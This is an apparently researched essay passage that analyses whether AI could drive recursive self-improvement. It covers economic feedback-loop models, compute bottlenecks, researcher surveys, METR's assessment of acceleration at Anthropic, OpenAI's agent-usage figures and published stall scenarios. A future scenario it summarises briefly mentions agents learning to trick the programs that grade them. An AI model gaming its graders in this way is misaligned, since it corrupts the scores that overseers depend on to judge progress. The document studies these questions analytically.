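*R* works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which spreads when each infected person infects more than one other. The effects of a small gain in capability grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

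Burtsev then considers a research paradigm with a limit. Capability *x* runs from 0 today to 1, the most the paradigm can deliver, and research gets harder at the rate *σ* = 2/(1 − *x*). That rate is 2 today, 4 when *x* is 0.5 and 20 when *x* is 0.9. The numerator of 2 is illustrative, not measured.

If the realised gain *χa* stays at 10, *R* is 5(1 − *x*). The table compares this case with a realised gain of 3. The speeds come from Burtsev's growth equation without its time delay, and a speed of 1 is the starting pace.

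| Capability *x* | *R* if gain is 10 | Speed of progress | *R* if gain is 3 | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 37 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 119 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 81 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.002 |

With a gain of 10, the loop speeds up progress until *x* reaches 0.8. After that, AI helps research as much as it did before, but the remaining ideas get harder to find even faster, so progress slows. The model shows how progress could stall before the end of a paradigm, though the stall comes very late, since progress doesn't drop below its starting speed until *x* is about 0.993.

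With a gain of 3, the loop speeds up progress only until *x* reaches a third. Progress never gets much faster than it was at the start, and by 0.9 it has slowed to 15% of its starting pace, which looks far more like the predicted stall. The same equations can therefore produce an explosion or a long standstill. Nobody has measured the gain or knows where human level falls on the scale. Burtsev puts AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8 only for illustration.

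AI's help can also speed up progress a great deal without amplifying itself. In Burtsev's scenarios, *χ* starts at 0.5 and rises with capability. Without any feedback, AGI would arrive after 24 years, a figure chosen to match expert surveys, and ASI would take another 72. When *a* is 0.5, *R* never reaches 1, but ASI still arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. When *a* is 3, *R* rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI, yet AGI arrives after 13 years and ASI 12 years later. When *a* is 15, ASI follows AGI in less than six months. These scenarios aren't forecasts, but they reveal a gap in premise 4, because a loop that isn't self-amplifying could still be strong enough to carry progress from AGI to ASI.

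### No particular level of intelligence

In Burtsev's model, *R* depends on how a laboratory works as well as on how clever its AI is, so the threshold at which progress starts to feed itself doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability. A company with a mediocre AI and quick, dependable testing could pass the threshold before a company that has a better AI but must wait months for a training run to test its ideas. Human researchers can stay involved throughout, so long as they don't hold up the results. Premise 3 treats the missing ability as a requirement, whereas in this model it is one of several influences on *a* and *χ*.

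Fast progress doesn't show that *R* is above 1. Extra money and chips speed up research, but in the basic version of the model they leave *R* unchanged. A loop that has just become self-amplifying can also look like ordinary growth for a while.

The time it takes to turn an improvement into a better research system also limits the pace of progress. Burtsev assumes this takes half a year. An extra gain would then take at least 1.9 years to double if *R* is 1.2, or at least 2.6 months if *R* is 5, however fast research runs. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't reach infinity unless the time for each cycle of improvement rapidly approaches zero. Large training runs take weeks or months, which makes a fast but finite acceleration more likely.

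Companies also learn from one another. Suppose there are only two companies, and each gain at one leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Gains would shrink at each step if either company learned only from itself, but the two together have a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so their combined gains grow. Figures from a single company could therefore miss a feedback loop across the industry.

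A new paradigm can restart amplification after it has faded. With a gain of 10 and *x* at 0.9, *R* is 0.5. If a breakthrough then raised the limit from 1 to 2, *R* would rise to 5.5. So the argument for a stall holds only if AI is poor at finding new paradigms and people are slow to find them.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a matching condition that they can partly estimate from data. In their model, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each of these three links has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress feeds itself, with no extra staff or chips, if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

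They estimate the link from effort to algorithms at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling the effort therefore eventually doubles the efficiency. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* treats this link as the central question for a world where digital researchers do the research. While people still do part of it, the other two links matter just as much.

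Judging from past models, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort. Each point, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers estimated in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 index points since February 2025, so this works out to about 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have required roughly a tenfold boost. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

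At 9%, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56. AI would substantially speed up its own development, but each gain would lead to a smaller one, and the total would level off at about 2.3 times the first gain.

This conclusion depends heavily on the first link. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the others unchanged lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% a point, which would mean the loop is already self-amplifying. But the threshold could also be higher, because research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

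The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so the latest index points probably help more than the earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-amplifying progress in the near future.

### A loop that needs only some abilities

The feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might keep getting better at optimising code and training methods, where a program can measure success, while improving slowly at running a business or judging what a customer wants. It would then drive its own improvement without the last 5 to 10 percent of general capability, contrary to premise 3.

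The gains from a narrow loop could also end early. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and then the gains would stop. Some components also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to optimise, and further gains then depend on progress elsewhere.

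A narrow loop may or may not eventually spread to the missing abilities. An AI optimising for benchmarks might find a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything, or it might equally get very good at benchmarks without finding one.

### If the human share keeps shrinking

Most earlier models of an intelligence explosion start from an AI that can do all of AI research. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates all of it, but progress can still feed itself if two conditions hold. The share of work that only people can do has to shrink quickly enough, or people become the bottleneck. A fixed stock of chips also has to support a fast-growing amount of AI labour, because otherwise the same labour is spread over more tasks.

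Tadepalli estimates the human share from METR's time horizons by treating every task shorter than the horizon as automated. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still did 40% of the work today, they would do 16% after one doubling and about 1% after four. This decline is much faster than the condition requires.

The efficiency condition is only narrowly met. Each doubling of research inputs has made AI about 2.1 times more efficient, and self-amplification requires a factor above 2. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. The input ranges reflect disagreement between published estimates, so 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the runs, which is a firmer result. If the model is right,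 a shortage of AI labour is more likely to stop the loop than a shortage of AI ability, the opposite of premise 3.

The weak point is using task length to measure difficulty. Choosing a research direction may take an afternoon, but it might be harder for AI than a month of coding. If some tasks can't be automated however long the horizon becomes, the human share of the work stops shrinking at, say, 5%, and progress eventually stops amplifying itself. Before that, research could still approach a 20-fold speedup, the cap set by a 5% human share, or a much higher cap if AI labour can partly make up for scarce human judgement.

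*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. It says current systems are below the threshold but probably approaching it. Much of the disagreement over premises 3 and 4 is therefore about whether the human share of the work will keep shrinking or level off.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

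Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments use. If progress requires more experiments as well as more thought, large numbers of automated researchers will end up waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

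They looked at how the laboratories responded as computing became much cheaper over the decade relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory that can easily substitute computing power for researchers will use much more of it per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions won't. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of this response. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power, and a self-amplifying loop is possible on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, computing power eventually becomes the bottleneck.

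| What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in general | 2.58 | AI labour can replace computing power |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10, in effect zero | More AI labour achieves little without more computing power |

The estimates disagree because the largest models grew so quickly. Computing became cheaper per unit, but experiments near the size of the largest model became more expensive, and their cost rose faster than researchers' pay. Labs kept buying these experiments anyway. If only experiments of that size matter, this suggests that labs could not replace them with anything else.

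Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both use only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which is a serious problem for an estimate that depends on that number. The more optimistic estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently.

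An AI that was better than people at designing small experiments and extrapolating from them would need fewer chips to make the same progress. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale reliably predict full-scale results, a laboratory can run 1,000 of them with the computing power that one full-scale experiment needs. An AI without this skill would need more large experiments, so a lack of research taste does more damage when computing power is limited. Poor research taste combined with limited computing power may be the best case for premise 4.

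### Friction and diminishing returns

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. *Lossy self-improvement*, his early 2026 essay in Interconnects, gives three reasons. First, AI is good at optimising a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Second, each additional agent run in parallel adds less benefit, because agents think alike and people have to direct them. Third, company leaders will always have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips.

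Lambert illustrates the limits on parallel work with a researcher who can keep three or four agents busy. Some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. The Navier–Stokes proof weakens this argument, at least for verifiable work, because OpenAI's staff made only a handful of decisions about how to direct the agents.

His other two points have held up better. Agents still struggle with open-ended research. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents trying to speed up the training of a small model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Friction limits the speedup, but that limit is not necessarily low. Lambert thinks that AI could soon replace most remote workers and still not bring about a new paradigm, which is close to the conclusion of the four premises.

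Whether progress looks like a straight line also depends on the scale. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, METR's time horizon doubles with every five-point gain on Epoch's index, so the index's steady rise of about 17 points a year corresponds to horizons growing more than tenfold a year.

Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but thinks diminishing returns would still prevent runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he adds that running many agents at once makes work faster but helps much less with harder problems. Both essays note that better data could change the result.

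Other estimates put the loop closer to the threshold. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be about 1.8 times stronger to reach the threshold, while Tadepalli's central estimate is just above it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what AI adds to research now, whereas Tadepalli projects past trends. Estimates that range from a tenth of the required strength to slightly more than enough can't support a confident prediction either way.

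Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects further arguments. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each step of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to come by. Both trends make *σ* larger, but they don't show that it exceeds *χa*. Dwarkesh Patel, who doubted in 2025 that AI would soon learn on the job, now argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does well, because great persistence can find many improvements that people have missed. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, which would be unlikely if the feedback loop were very weak.

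### What researchers expect

Experts disagree in similar ways. Toner and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which brought together people from AI companies, universities, government and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a plateau that left AI below people in some key areas. Besides the expanding pie, the report describes an "explosion", in which AI soon overcomes each bottleneck; a "fizzle", in which automation spreads but brings too little progress to sustain itself; and a future that follows Amdahl's law, in which the tasks AI can't do limit the pace of progress.

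Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. When AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side blamed a lack of general intelligence and the other blamed poor software. Automating more tasks may likewise look like momentum to one side and like finishing the easy part to the other. Toner and colleagues rank research work from engineering through experiments and ideas up to strategy. AI may show little sign of progress on strategy until shortly before it can do everything, so weak research judgement today is poor evidence that the human share of the work will stop shrinking.

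Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned limits on data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

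The company researchers have seen more of the technology, but they work for firms that profit from optimism, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to join such firms. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited some through personal connections, so the sample wasn't random. The interviews also predate the mathematical results of 2026.

Fifteen of the 25 separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. Epoch AI's later finding that models preferred their own output to better human work supports this view. If people have to sort through everything AI proposes, more proposals will mean more work for them, and the human share of the work could grow as AI gets faster.

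## What laboratories have measured of AI speeding up AI research

Estimates of the feedback loop's strength depend on how much AI helps researchers today, and until recently outsiders had little evidence beyond the companies' own accounts. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI.

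### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of evidence, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

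The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR considers the uncertainty wider than that interval and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders can't see some of this acceleration. Anthropic reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace hadn't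 otherwise changed. The exclusion of unreleased models may be one reason the best public score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising at a steady rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI, though with much uncertainty, and thinks other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of that increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making its progress about 1.7 times faster.

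METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months and found no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. This counts against the view that a shortage of expert data or chips will soon cause a stall. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

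### What METR could not publish or measure

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic made cuts to a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

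The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement, but has some reasons to trust it. Mowshowitz says the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own forecast. METR also concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration, so it didn't just accept the company's account.

The index could be wrong in either direction. It mainly covers verifiable tasks, so it may overstate progress on the open-ended work that matters most to the argument for a stall. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, in which case part of the apparent doubling is a return to a normal pace. But METR says that the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects, and that some growth rates have recently increased again.

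Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI has published two accounts of its own research, in September and November 2026. In the September post, OpenAI reported that its coding agents, which had worked fewer total hours than its researchers before June, now worked more. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. This measures effort, not output, since eight hours spent on a useless experiment still count as a full agent-workday.

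In October, each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's daily use cost $2,400 at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Researchers were also running more experiments each, with a record number in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown by then.

The agents often needed help. By October, they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, double the rate in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention, according to the September post. That figure doesn't show whether people made quick corrections or supplied the decisions that made the tasks succeed.

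OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows for human direction, an agent can meet it and still fail most half-day tasks when it works alone.

Agents' success varied greatly by type of work. OpenAI reported in November that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The 25% rate suggests that AI lacks more than research taste, because writing that code is engineering work and programmers can test much of the result.

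OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). By the same reasoning, a team whose agents made everyone 12 times as productive should be willing to give up more than 90% of its people. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues, so 1.7 could be too low.

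OpenAI's progress on capability indexes suggests a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index shows leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the actual change could be larger because the periods overlap. Still, a doubling at one company is weak evidence of a doubling across the industry.

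### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the pre-training researchers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea they named. AI had only helped carry out those ideas.

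Some of the researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring, however, credited people with every idea they named for either model.

This change took only a few months, but the evidence for it is a few people's recollections. It is also hard to assign credit for an idea that comes out of a conversation. The researchers still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, though one had no confidence that this would last.

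### Anthropic's own experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses data up to May 2026, describes tests on tasks that become progressively less defined. In the most tightly defined test, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small AI model as much as it can while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are no reason to expect a 52-fold speedup in real training.

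A more open-ended project tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the actual gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which used about $18,000 of computing power.

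The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They spent perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, if each person worked a normal week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. So the experiment is good evidence that agents can search for a method when they have a reliable score to improve. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could have picked the problem, or noticed that the score was a poor guide to what works at full scale.

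Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5 in 51% of cases and the one from Mythos Preview in 64%.

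The improvement is more informative than the win rate, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful as a second opinion when a project has gone wrong, but researchers would lose a lot by always following its advice.

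In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge their contributions. The work Claude led can't account for most of the acceleration that METR found. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, work would have gone only about 1.35 times faster (1/0.74). Most of the gain presumably came from AI assistance on projects that people led.

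### Why code volume misleads

Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. Claude's share was above 90% in September, according to the company's October securities filing. Anthropic also reported that code per engineer rose to 8 times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and to more than 45 times that level in the third.

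If research sped up in proportion to code output, it would have become more than five times as fast between those two quarters, but METR saw no speedup close to that size. Anthropic acknowledges that the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

When AI makes code easier to write, people also take on work they would otherwise skip. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, but without Claude, nobody would have done it. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of saved labour exaggerates their value to research.

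Code volume still gives some information about research output. Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, 8 times as much code implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. In one simple model, if an input accounts for a share *a* of research, multiplying that input by *g* multiplies output by *g*^*a*. If coding accounts for a third of research, 8 times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2), and if it accounts for half, output is 2.8 times as high.

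Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code. Under that assumption, and with the same two shares, the third quarter's 45-fold growth in code would imply that output had risen 3.6-fold or 6.7-fold. Much of the extra code was therefore probably worth less than the code people used to write.

### Why staff estimates mislead

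In a spring 2026 survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median reported gain was fourfold. By October, informal polls on the company's Slack put the gain at around 12-fold for its most capable internal model. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) also criticised the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions.

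People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes METR's trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

The tools have improved greatly since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date. METR tried to repeat the measurement with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, but the experiment may have missed the programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI. METR (2026) concluded that the true speedup among these could be much higher than the one it measured. Controlled trials may therefore now understate the benefit of AI, although staff surveys can overstate it.

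Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would overstate the acceleration of AI progress, because progress also needs computing power, which doesn't increase just because people work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the fourfold claim to mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and calls this very unlikely. If labour counts for 40% of progress in the simple model above, making everyone four times as fast speeds up progress only about 1.7-fold, and making them 12 times as fast speeds it up 2.7-fold. These figures are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, but the 40% is only an example.

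### From deciding to communicating

OpenAI sorts its agents' work using Epoch AI's six phases of AI research. The table adds evidence from both companies. Percentages are success rates on tasks OpenAI's researchers gave agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the overall rates for building, analysis and communication.

| Phase | What it covers | What AI contributes | What people still do |
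|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Very little high-level planning at OpenAI | Set priorities and choose which ideas and results to pursue |
| Design | Research ideas and technical plans | Some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra; every experiment in Anthropic's supervision project | Supply most of the central ideas |
| Build | Code and data | Most of Anthropic's code; 43% on research infrastructure, 25% on serving code | Review code and correct agents |
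| Run | Training runs, tests and hardware | 79% on monitoring runs, 35% on launching them | Step in on most launches |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models | 58% | Decide which results to trust |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and progress reports | 69% | Judge the quality of scientific writing |

People are most clearly needed in the first two phases, as premise 3 predicts. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning. This measure may understate AI's role in decisions, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the code for its replacement may run to thousands of lines.

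In the later phases, agents did worse at building than at analysis or communication, even though code is supposed to be their strength. This doesn't fit the idea that AI has mastered everything except judgement. A 58% success rate also doesn't mean that AI can do 58% of the analysis in a research project, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may ask an agent to plot a result without asking it whether to believe the result.

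Every phase also involves judgement. OpenAI's staff told the company that agents sometimes produced "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone used it at larger scale. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Anthropic's staff also have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

Some of the review work is already moving to AI. An automated reviewer at Anthropic reads every proposed change to the company's code. A test on past changes showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's chatbot website. At OpenAI, several teams held sessions to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. People are evidently spending less time on technical support, but premise 3 is about a different kind of work.

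### Acceleration before full generality

These measurements rule out the strongest version of premise 4, in which AI can't speed up AI research much until it has the missing ability. If METR is roughly right, AI has already raised the pace of Anthropic's research by more than half while people still provide most of the direction. If closing the remaining gap would have taken ten years without AI's help, a steady 1.7-fold speedup would shorten that to about six.

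This assumes that the speedup applies to the abilities AI still lacks. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at mathematics and code while their research taste develops at the old pace. Claude has made better choices at difficult moments in research sessions, which suggests that its judgement is improving too, but nobody has measured whether that improvement is speeding up.

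Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good taste, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration". It says that new paradigms arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a good argument that people could direct much more research than they do now, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would compound. The speedup would level off if the human share of the work stopped shrinking.

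METR's estimate doesn't show whether the loop is self-amplifying either. It covers only one year, during which Anthropic's computing power also kept growing, and a single improvement in tools could have doubled the pace of research without causing any further acceleration.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The share of research that Claude leads rose very quickly between February and August, but at 26%, a share heading for 100% can look the same as one that will level off at 80%. If it levels off at 80%, the people doing the remaining 20% would limit the speedup to fivefold.

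A clearer test would compare the pace of progress over several years, adjusting for growth in computing power and staff. If AI's contribution rose from 1.7-fold to 3-fold and then 6-fold, and each increase took a smaller gain in capability than the last, the case for a self-amplifying loop would be much stronger. If it stayed near 2-fold while Claude's share of the code and experiments approached 100%, human decisions or scarce computing power would probably be holding research back. Outsiders can't run this test unless companies publish comparable figures every year, including results for unreleased models.

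## How long nearly general systems could stay in wide use without improving themselves

Governments have to plan for AI before any company has published several years of comparable figures, so some public bodies and think tanks have described a range of possible futures. In a few of these, progress stalls or slows for years. Those few scenarios are the most detailed published descriptions of a world like the one the four premises lead to.

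### Stalls in published scenarios

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. From expert consultations and evidence up to October 2025, they concluded that all four were plausible, but they didn't assign probabilities.

To make the paths concrete, they estimated the length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030. For the stall, they assumed that AI would level off at double its 2025 time horizons, which gives about four hours for software tasks. For the slowdown, they assumed that each further doubling would take 30% longer, which gives two days. AI had already passed the four-hour level when the OECD published the paper in February 2026. It has probably reached the two-day level too, since METR's latest estimate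 is at least 16 hours, or two working days.

The stall the OECD describes is also far below human level. The paper rates AI on nine abilities, such as creativity and social interaction, on a scale where 5 is human level. In the stall, every ability stays at 2 or 3, where it stood in late 2024.

Britain's Government Office for Science puts the slowdown later, after 2028, in two of the five futures in its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". In Slow Burn, the causes are scarce computing power, the limits of current architectures and a lack of good data on specialised work. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. By 2030, AI in both futures writes nearly all code and beats experts at verifiable work, but it is still weak at new insights, open-ended tasks and retaining skills it learns in use. It speeds up AI research without fully automating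 it, which largely matches premises 2 and 3. The office doesn't estimate how likely any of the five futures is.

GO-Science meant even the lowest point on its capability scale to describe AI much stronger than that of June 2026. It described this AI as weak at open-ended work and unable to drive scientific breakthroughs by itself. Six months later, the part about breakthroughs is already out of date, because an internal Claude model has found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis without human input. The part about open-ended work has remained more accurate.

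Progress levels off much earlier, by late 2026, in the "Plateau" scenario of *The future of AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published in July 2025. Developers have used up the good text on the internet, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt, with five times as much computing power as anyone has used for a public model.

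CFG wrote two endings. In the first, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse, and investors cautiously return during 2028. In the second, the model works, and a rival matches it four months later. A single training run therefore determines whether the plateau lasts for years, as in the first ending, or less than a year, as in the second. In reality, the best systems were still improving quickly in late 2026, and investors were still spending heavily.

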